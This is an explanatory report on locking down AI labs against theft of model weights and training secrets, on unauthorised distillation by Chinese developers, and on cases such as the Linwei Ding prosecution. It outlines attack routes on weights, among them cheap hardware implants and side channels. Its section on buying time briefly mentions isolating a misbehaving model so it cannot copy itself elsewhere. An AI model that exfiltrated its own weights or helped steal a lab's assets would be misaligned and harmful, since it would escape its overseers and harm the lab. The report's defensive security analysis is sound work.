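# Locking Down AI Labs Against Espionage, and How Far Chinese AI Depends on Copied Work

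## What can be stolen or copied from an AI lab?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Most come from three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers usually trail by about half a year, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn's (2026) testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

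People disagree about why the gap is so small. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, concluded that "much of [China's] apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models." If the committees are right, securing American labs and stopping the copying could set China back a long way, but the same measures would achieve much less at the same cost if they are mostly wrong. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what a lab holds that is worth taking and what a rival could do with it.

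### How developers make a frontier model

A model is a network of simple calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training is the long process of adjusting the weights until the model gives good answers. A leading model is built in stages, and building one from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

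To build a model, developers first gather text, code and images from across the internet, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and set the proportions of different subjects and languages. Much of the raw material is public, but the cleaned collection usually isn't, and neither is the knowledge of which mixture worked and which ones wasted a training run.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model through this collection of billions or trillions of examples, while a program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the model predicts the material better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. A rival would want its weights and the training recipe behind them: the design of the network, the settings, the order of the steps, and the record of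 what failed.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. This used to require a lot of human writing, but developers now generate more of the examples with other models. A set of examples is much smaller than a pretraining dataset. The examples can also come from any model, including a competitor's, which is why so much of the argument about copying concerns this stage.

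In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. The valuable things to steal or copy are the problem sets, the automatic checkers, the know-how for running such training, and the models' written working, called reasoning traces, which many providers hide from customers.

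Once a lab deploys a model, through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call, anyone with an account can collect its outputs. The lab also has to keep the weights on the machines that run the model for customers, so there are more places from which someone could steal them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops.

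### What each asset is worth to someone else

Anyone with a model's weights and the hardware to run it can use it the same day, without doing any research of their own. They can also remove its safety training, as Thiergart pointed out, and the original developer can no longer control how they use it. They can fine-tune the model, and studying the weights closely may reveal some of the methods used to make it, but the weights don't include instructions for building its successor.

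Those instructions are the algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train a model well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls them "insights" and includes methods for pretraining, for the later training stages, and for running a finished model more cheaply or getting better answers from it. The study reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Taken at face value, that average means a lab whose methods are a year behind needs about three times as much computing to keep up.

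Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's preferences between answers. A rival that obtained it before its inventors published could have made every language model it trained from then on much more usable, though it would not have gained a ready-made model. Using the technique takes chips, data and engineers, so the same stolen description could be very valuable to a large Chinese technology company and nearly worthless to a criminal gang, except as something to sell.

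Secrets can also leak more easily than weights. The weights are a huge file that a company can keep on a few guarded servers, while a training trick may be a couple of lines of code, or a sentence that one engineer mentions to another at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that how hard a secret is to keep depends on how small it is, how many employees need it, where it is written down, and whether outsiders can infer it from the finished product. They found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. They add that secrets expire, some within weeks, as others discover them independently or the field moves past them.

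A model's outputs are the easiest thing to collect and contain the least information about how the developer made the model. Each output shows how the model answered a particular question, sometimes with part of its reasoning.

Chips contain no secrets about training, but nobody trains a frontier model without them. Lohn counts the billions of dollars' worth smuggled into China among the ways the country acquires AI technology. Labs also depend on their engineers' experience, which is harder to copy. Lohn compares the problem to building an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. A thief with the designs would still face most of the difficulty, because the experience of keeping the machine running is in the heads of teams of engineers. Lohn expects this protection to weaken as companies write down more of their institutional knowledge for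 AI systems to use, since an intruder can copy written records.

### How the knowledge moves

Some of the routes out of a lab are plainly criminal, and others are how every technical field works.

| Route | What the receiver gets | What the receiver still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Whatever the intruder reaches: weights, code, documents | Run the weights on its own chips; or make sense of the code and repeat the training |
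| An insider who passes material on | The same kinds of file, with someone to explain which ones matter | The same work, with less guessing |
| Unauthorised distillation | Examples of a model's behaviour | Have a capable model of its own, sort good answers from bad, train on them |
| Hiring | Skill, judgement and a memory of what failed | Supply chips and data, and build the thing again |
| Reading papers | The method, as far as its inventors chose to describe it | Fill the gaps and get it working at scale |
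| Downloading open weights | A finished model | Adapt it; learn separately how to train the next one |
| Reimplementing a known result | Knowledge that the thing is possible | Nearly everything |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of getting at a lab's secrets. The twenty specialists at the workshop behind the study consistently worried most about human sources, ahead of hacking. These sources include employees who accidentally reveal something in a conference talk. The specialists rated several of the 44 as feasible even for an amateur with a budget of $1,000, among them exposed passwords and former employees. These are judgements about what could work, not a record of what has happened.

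The distinctions in the middle of the table are hard to draw when employees change jobs. An engineer who leaves with confidential files is an insider threat, but an ordinary job applicant with ten years of experience will also use much of what they learned at the old company in the new one. Lohn describes the Chinese government as using both rewards and pressure to bring researchers to China, and adds that American policies that put off foreign researchers helped it do so.

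Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely do this with their own models. It becomes unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules, for instance when a company collects answers through fake accounts to train a competing product. It is unclear whether this also breaks American law. Lohn reviewed the statutes on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage and wasn't certain that any of them covers it. Distillation can quickly spread the capabilities of the best models. But it needs an existing teacher, so it can't directly advance the state of the art, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

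Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and using them within the model's licence is not theft. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), notes that many Chinese labs initially built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. American companies now build on Chinese models too. For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

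Security can do least about the last row of the table. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, every competitor learned that having a model work through long intermediate steps was worth the expense, regardless of what OpenAI kept back about the training. A company could avoid this only by withholding the product itself, which gives rivals a reason to steal it. Lohn argued that because Chinese researchers couldn't try Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public in April 2026, stealing it was the way to find out what it could do.

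### The main Chinese developers

- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its reasoning model R1 made it famous in January 2025. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, reported in October that it was raising at least $12 billion, with backing from the technology group Tencent.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes Qwen, a broad family of models in many sizes.
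- Moonshot AI is a startup with money from Alibaba and Tencent. Its Kimi models are strongest at programming and at using software tools.
- Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and has state entities among its investors. It makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is a startup that listed on the stock market in January 2026, as Zhipu did, and earns most of its revenue outside China.
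- StepFun is a smaller startup that also releases open models.
- ByteDance, the group that created TikTok, makes the Doubao models.

A Bank of America analyst in Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing* counted more than 10 Chinese AI labs, while Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, described a changing group of dozens. These companies differ a lot in money, chips and staff, so proof that one copied something is weak evidence about the others.

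### What "dependence" could mean

Someone who claims that China depends on copied work could have any of three things in mind:

- copying happened, meaning that material from an American lab went into a Chinese model;
- copying helped, meaning that the model came out better, sooner or cheaper for it;
- without copying, the models would be much worse or would have arrived much later.

People often confuse whether copying happened, whether it helped, and whether it was needed, but these questions require very different evidence. In one undisputed case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in November 2024 how they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reporters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which The Straits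 Times published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. The case shows that copying happened, at least in a university project. Testing the Qwen model before and after the training would show whether the copying helped. Finding out whether the team needed it would require knowing how well they could have done with other material, such as answers written by people or by an open-weight model, or with reinforcement learning and no teacher.

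Outsiders can hardly ever run that last comparison for a company's flagship model, and the company has no reason to publish it. The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations answered that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own version. When the House committees say that much of the progress "rests on" extraction, they are also claiming that the models would be far behind without copying. Documents and account logs can show that copying took place, but they can't establish that further claim by themselves.

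A Chinese lab that invents good methods may still have needed American outputs to get full value from them, so evidence of invention doesn't rule out dependence. "Much later" also needs a number before anyone can argue about it. If a lab is six months behind and copying saved it three months, it would be nine months behind without copying. Whether that counts as dependence is partly a matter of taste, but a policy that adds three months to the gap is very different from one that adds three years.

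How much Chinese AI relies on copied work also depends on what counts as copying. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper. If learning from that paper counts as copying, then Chinese labs rely completely on copied work, as do OpenAI and Anthropic.

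## Who wants the labs locked down, and what would that involve?

Google published the transformer, but by 2024 the leading American labs had stopped publishing most of their advances. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this unpublished work was becoming America's most important defence secret, and that the labs protected it about as well as an ordinary startup would. His essay "Lock Down the Labs", part of the series *Situational Awareness*, is the best-known case for lockdown. Lockdown means defence-grade security for an AI lab, with vetted staff, isolated computing and tightly limited access to secrets.

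### Why Aschenbrenner put secrets before weights

Aschenbrenner thought American companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, as early as 2027. He most feared the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself. China could set copies of it to work on improving Chinese AI, and the United States would lose its lead even if Chinese labs had been far behind. He wasn't much worried about the theft of the weights of GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, because they would be of little use to a thief who lacked the recipe.

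The algorithmic secrets were more urgent because the labs were already discovering them. Aschenbrenner expected developers to run short of internet text to train on. He thought a method for overcoming this shortage, perhaps reinforcement learning or machine-generated data, would matter as much as the invention of language models. Someone who stole the method in 2024 could use it in every later training run, even if the labs had better security by 2027.

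He also estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, which is close to the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. Over several years that compounds to a factor of 10 to 100. He reckoned that American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled computing costs for Chinese labs, so a year of leaked methods could cancel their effect. But this arithmetic counts a whole year's progress, and a theft is worth only the part that the thief wouldn't have worked out or read about anyway.

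Aschenbrenner thought the labs could fix a lot of their security problems themselves. His model was the quantitative trading firm, which mostly keeps its secrets even though an employee could destroy its advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any particular breakthrough, which is few enough for a lab to vet and monitor closely.

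He didn't think private measures would stop China if it made the theft its first priority. A security expert, whom he doesn't name, had told him that China would probably still get the weights after a private crash programme, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance down to single digits. Aschenbrenner said he was no specialist in state secrets, but his list gives an idea of what he wanted:

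- data centres with no connection to outside networks, guarded like the most secure military bases, including the ones that run finished models;
- all research staff working inside SCIFs, the sealed facilities where US agencies handle their most sensitive secrets;
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave;
- sign-off by several people before any code runs;
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency (NSA) to break in.

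Aschenbrenner's historical precedent is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a candidate material for controlling a chain reaction, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. Early the next year Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite incorrectly. The German project had no published figure to check his against, and it turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it. Secrecy helped so much because Fermi's figure would have corrected the Germans' error, but it would have done little against a rival who measured correctly.

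### The argument as premises

Aschenbrenner's case for lockdown needs four things to be true:

1. Advanced AI will decide which country is militarily dominant.
2. The United States has a lead worth protecting.
3. Theft would erase the lead.
4. Companies won't pay for enough security on their own.

The claim about military power is a forecast, and most of the argument's urgency depends on it. If the forecast is wrong, a stolen model is mainly a commercial loss, and it is hard to justify treating a software company like a weapons plant.

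By most accounts the United States has a lead over China, though a small one. A 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cited experts who put the Chinese lag at seven to ten months, and Lohn's more recent figure is about half a year. Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but he also predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026 with Chinese labs close behind. The leaks he predicted could explain this, but so could Chinese labs finding the methods themselves.

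The claim that theft would erase the lead is partly factual, though a thief would still need its own chips and engineers. Aschenbrenner answered that China might build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and might be less cautious, so equal models would be enough for it to win. That is another forecast, and it is less certain than the claim that a stolen file is useful.

The economic claim is the best supported of the four. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown for security may lose customers to one that doesn't, while most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States is better off doing research at 90% speed and keeping the advantage than going at full speed and keeping none because everything leaks. Total leakage is an extreme case, but labs do have a commercial incentive to put speed ahead of security. *AI Security Priorities*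 (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and specialists, likewise recommends public money for protections that a company can't justify commercially. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs, and they disclosed that the firm could profit from the recommendations.

### RAND's five levels

Aschenbrenner referred readers to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, for the practical details. Sella Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and the AI labs, and sorted 38 ways to steal a model's weights into nine categories. The methods range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to tampering with equipment, reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions, and armed break-ins. Nevo's team found that attackers had already used the vast majority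 of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an intruder full remote control of a computer.

The specialists then scored how feasible each method was for five kinds of attacker. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for capable states. Each security level provides the protection needed against one kind of attacker and includes everything from the levels below it.

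| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme to detect insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
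| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, occasional integrity tests of staff; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervision of everyone with access, hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources; eight layers |

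Limiting the rate at which data can leave a lab makes a model's weights slower to steal. If the weights fill one terabyte and the only line out of the room carries one megabyte a second, copying them would take more than eleven days, which gives the guards time to notice. Plenty of ordinary text could still get through. Some of the specialists considered such limits extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

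SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the chip protects data while processing it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read the weights. The specialists overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in 2024.

A speed limit gives almost no protection to algorithmic secrets, which RAND left out of its 2024 report partly because they are much harder to contain. In RAND's follow-up, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five matching levels for them. The best-developed defences therefore protect model weights, which Aschenbrenner thought less urgent to secure than algorithmic secrets.

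The levels rest mostly on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

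### A working day at SL5

The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of its standard, came out in March 2026. It is meant to guard against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

Under the draft, a researcher who works directly with a protected model would leave her phone outside and pass through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. The room behind it would have no windows, and its walls would muffle sound and block radio signals. All equipment would use wired connections. A second cleared person would have to be present at all times.

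She also can't try out a few lines of code on the model, because the draft forbids interactive programming next to the weights. She has to write the code elsewhere on the lab's isolated network, have it tested, and get it cryptographically signed before it runs. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, one of them an official custodian. If she wants to send the whole model to another data centre, someone has to carry it there on an encrypted disk. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could rule out training a model across several sites.

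Researchers can still run quick experiments on confined machines outside the weights area, and AI models may write and run some of them. The network connecting these machines has no internet access either. Any new dataset or outside code a researcher wants is held in a separate staging area for automatic screening, and a person examines whatever is flagged.

The rules would also cover employees' private lives. Employees would fill in a background form modelled on the one for government clearances. Those in the highest tiers would also sit for interviews and supply references, and weight custodians would be rescreened every 13 months. Depending on their tier, staff would report foreign contacts, give notice of travel, and accept limits on second jobs and later employment. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's former chief risk officer, described in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*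 (2025) how the agency introduced some similar controls after Edward Snowden's leaks, including closer monitoring of staff and a rule that two people must approve high-risk tasks.

It is less clear how many employees would live like this. Nevo, speaking about protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that SL5 would not put a whole company into a SCIF, because most work in a lab doesn't require reading the full weights. But the draft standard counts secrets as well as models as protected information, and it puts every system with network access to that information inside a hardened zone. It also says the choice of building rules depends on whether the lab wants to prevent the theft of algorithms too. Protecting weights might therefore disrupt the work of a small group, while protecting algorithmic secrets could affect much of the research staff.

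### How far the labs have got

The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It isn't asking them to work this way today. The Task Force had about 40 members in May 2025 and now has a technical group of 100. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it.

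So far the draft covers only the parts that take longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetting. Three large questions remain: whether a private company can vet people well enough without government powers, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has poisoned, and whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a state. Chips are another obstacle, because commercial suppliers don't design them to resist physical attack, and in Nvidia's Blackwell generation memory isolation depends on a separate processor. A lab that wants stronger protection has to persuade the manufacturer before the design is final.

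Labs disclose little about their present level. Google DeepMind put itself at 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4 in 2024, according to Aschenbrenner. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4 measures, and that some were far behind. She stressed that this was her own impression. The same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as meant partly to prevent theft of the model's weights. The "3" is a step on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond to SL3. None of these statements comes from an independent audit against RAND's list.

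Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, gave a bleaker account after talking to insiders at several labs in an investigation coordinated with the State Department. Its founders, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) about researchers working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. They also heard of a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. This was poor reasoning, since a thief can keep a stolen model secret. It would be just as weak to infer theft from a resemblance, because a Chinese lab may have developed a similar model without stealing anything.

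To protect their sources, the Harrises didn't say which lab had which problem, so outsiders can't check the stories or tell how common such habits were. The State Department said the findings didn't represent the government's view, and Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. According to *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), a second Gladstone report, from April 2025, described two attacks, one costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre and one that reconstructed a small model's design from its hardware's power use.

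### Milder and stricter versions

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, wants the strictest security only for the most dangerous models. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information and keep the weights and new methods secret. For high-risk models he proposes data centres that the government audits, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that makes the methods state secrets. He would set the thresholds by abilities such as long-range planning and acting without human direction. This would spare most of the industry, but someone would have to recognise a high-risk model early enough for it to be trained in a secure building.

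The Cipher Brief piece concentrates on models that labs use internally but haven't released, since these can be well ahead of anything on sale. It proposes that intelligence agencies warn labs about attacks, that agencies publish voluntary guidelines, and that one agency take charge of supporting the sector. The labs would remain private and choose what to adopt. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, described in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, goes some way toward this by directing the Pentagon and other agencies to help willing companies protect their best models, including by vetting staff.

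The option at the other end is a government-run project, like the wartime bomb project. Supporters point out that only the state can investigate applicants thoroughly, imprison people for leaking, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how states attack. But Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way yet to connect a model to the internet and be certain that nobody can extract its weights. That would be equally true of a model the Pentagon owned. Government agencies have also lost secrets on a huge scale, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions the theft of 22 million security clearance files. Nevo has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5, in IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

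Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic and resigned in September 2026, concentrates on hiring. On a podcast that October, he said the labs do no background checks for what could be a superweapon, and he pointed to the restrictions on companies such as SpaceX. He also believes that Chinese spies already work at both labs. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* presents him as an advocate of mandatory checks and possibly of aerospace-style hiring limits. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives a more qualified account, in which he admits that he is no security specialist, rejects a witch hunt, and says he isn't necessarily asking for nationalisation. He expects a ban on Chinese nationals but calls it sad, because they are his friends.

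### Security as a way to buy time

Some people want lockdown mainly because they think advanced AI is dangerous whoever builds it. A developer that finds a serious problem can pause to fix it only while it is ahead, unless it is willing to let a rival pass. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin, for example to spend six extra months making sure a superhuman system was safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. By that standard, the present lead of half a year already leaves little margin.

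Thiergart makes a related case for isolation. She doesn't believe anyone can contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she thinks strong barriers could keep a misbehaving model from copying itself elsewhere while researchers look for a better solution. Coxon argues that slowing down would do less harm than people fear, because China copies so much that it would slow down too. That argument holds only if Chinese progress depends on American progress. None of these arguments gives a company a reason to give up its lead for the sake of caution when it also has American competitors.

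Time is also the main practical difficulty. Arnold points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use of SL5 would be to protect a lab that is close to automating AI research, and note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. Their own target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, so even if everything goes to plan, the protection may arrive after the model it is meant for. Aschenbrenner foresaw the resulting choice, which is either to carry on and risk handing the model to China or to wait for the security and risk losing the lead.

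In 2024 he thought China probably hadn't yet made stealing AI its top priority, so the labs only had to stay ahead of the spying they actually faced. Some improvements also don't need years of preparation. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a shared collection of security tools and guidance as the most cost-effective measure, and a lab could start using that without new buildings or chips.

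## Has anyone stolen a frontier model or its secrets?

No public evidence shows that China has obtained the weights of an American frontier model, or that a Chinese lab has built a better model with stolen American secrets. In the best-documented theft, a Google engineer took plans for AI supercomputers and hoped to build a company in China. Companies have also reported a few intrusions, and many people have given warnings without publishing evidence.

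### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of chips to train one model. In May 2022 he began copying text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Within about a year he had uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

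Prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets in this material. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates all of these, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*. The list includes no model weights or recipe for training a model. It would mainly interest someone who already had thousands of chips and wanted to build a supercomputer from them.

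Ding began the uploads the same month he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing startup called Rongshu. According to The Wire China's coverage of the trial, Rongshu then offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,000 a month. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to tell the staff about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge wasn't once they had left the job. He had already uploaded nearly 600 documents by then.

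He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. That November he presented it in Beijing at an event run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for startups. On one slide he said that fewer than ten people in the world could build a system of tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. On another he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. He also applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and listed state-owned organisations as prospective customers.

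It is much less clear whether anyone in China got the documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded them or opened them after uploading them. The closest thing to a transfer was a video he shared with MiraclePlus, in which prosecutors said he presented Google's technology as his own product. He also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

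A defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. His testimony was meant to help Ding, but technical staff at a Chinese employer had raised a related doubt before any prosecution. They told Ding's recruiter that Google had developed most of its infrastructure for itself and that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Ding's company, Zhisuan, had two other full-time employees, and the FBI searched his home about three months after he incorporated it. No public evidence connects the files to an improvement in any Chinese model.

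In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The Justice Department called this the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

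The dates were a problem for the judge because Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023, but the evidence of his interest in Chinese state customers came from that autumn. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's conclusion that by autumn Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government." The judge saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding planned to give officials the secrets.

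Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September, he described it as systematic and brazen, and gave Ding one day less than a year in prison. That was above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

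In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five companies tied to Ding, including Zhisuan and MiraclePlus. It said that Zhisuan had knowingly "engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, wording that leaves open whether the company gained anything. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but The Wire China reported that Ding had signed an agreement giving MiraclePlus a 7% stake.

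Engineers also take files to American rivals. Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project with thousands of files and founded a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months, longer than Ding's term, but President Trump pardoned him. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok model before a planned move to OpenAI. The company then sued OpenAI, which denied trying to get xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. An engineer who takes files to a new employer may be a spy, but many do it out of ambition, so prosecutors need separate evidence that a government was involved.

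### Intrusions that companies have reported

The clearest known theft of research information from a frontier lab happened at OpenAI in early 2023, and nobody has publicly tied it to China. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker entered an internal forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology and took details from their conversations. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board. They didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

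A staff forum is a likely place to find algorithmic secrets, but outsiders don't know which discussions the hacker read, so they can't judge how valuable the information was or whether it reached anyone else.

In 2026, hackers with a better-established link to China instead tried to get into other people's email accounts by impersonating American AI insiders, according to the security firm Proofpoint, which calls the group TA419. In February the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they used the names of two former US officials and invited experts to join an invented policy panel or help with a Senate report. In later messages they sent malicious software or tried to trick the recipients into giving up their passwords.

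*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Proofpoint attributed the campaign to China based on the software, the servers and the choice of targets. The group approached fewer than ten people, who worked on issues such as AI regulation and export controls. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to know how the United States makes policy and weren't trying to steal technology. The campaign is evidence of Chinese spying on the American AI debate, but it is little evidence of whether anyone has stolen the labs' secrets.

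In the documents for its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. This is stronger evidence than a remark in an interview because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Still, the passage quoted in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) doesn't specify who sent the applicants, whether any were hired, or what they wanted. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, but the device alone doesn't show who was listening.

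### Suspicions without published evidence

Jacob Coxon, a former researcher, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies already work at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NDTV, he pointed to the labs' rapid worldwide hiring and weak vetting. He didn't describe a particular spy or theft. Weak vetting makes it easier for a spy to get hired, which makes his claim more likely, but it can't justify a figure as precise as 90%. Even if he is right, the spies may not have reached anything important.

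In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept up with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). The officials may well have seen classified evidence, so their warning is a reason to take the threat seriously, but the public can't tell from it how many attempts succeeded.

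On 30 September, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to five AI firms to ask about attempts to steal their model weights. No replies appear to be public. A list of attempts, with dates and outcomes, would help outsiders far more than another general warning. A company that reported no attempts would also need to explain how it would have detected one.

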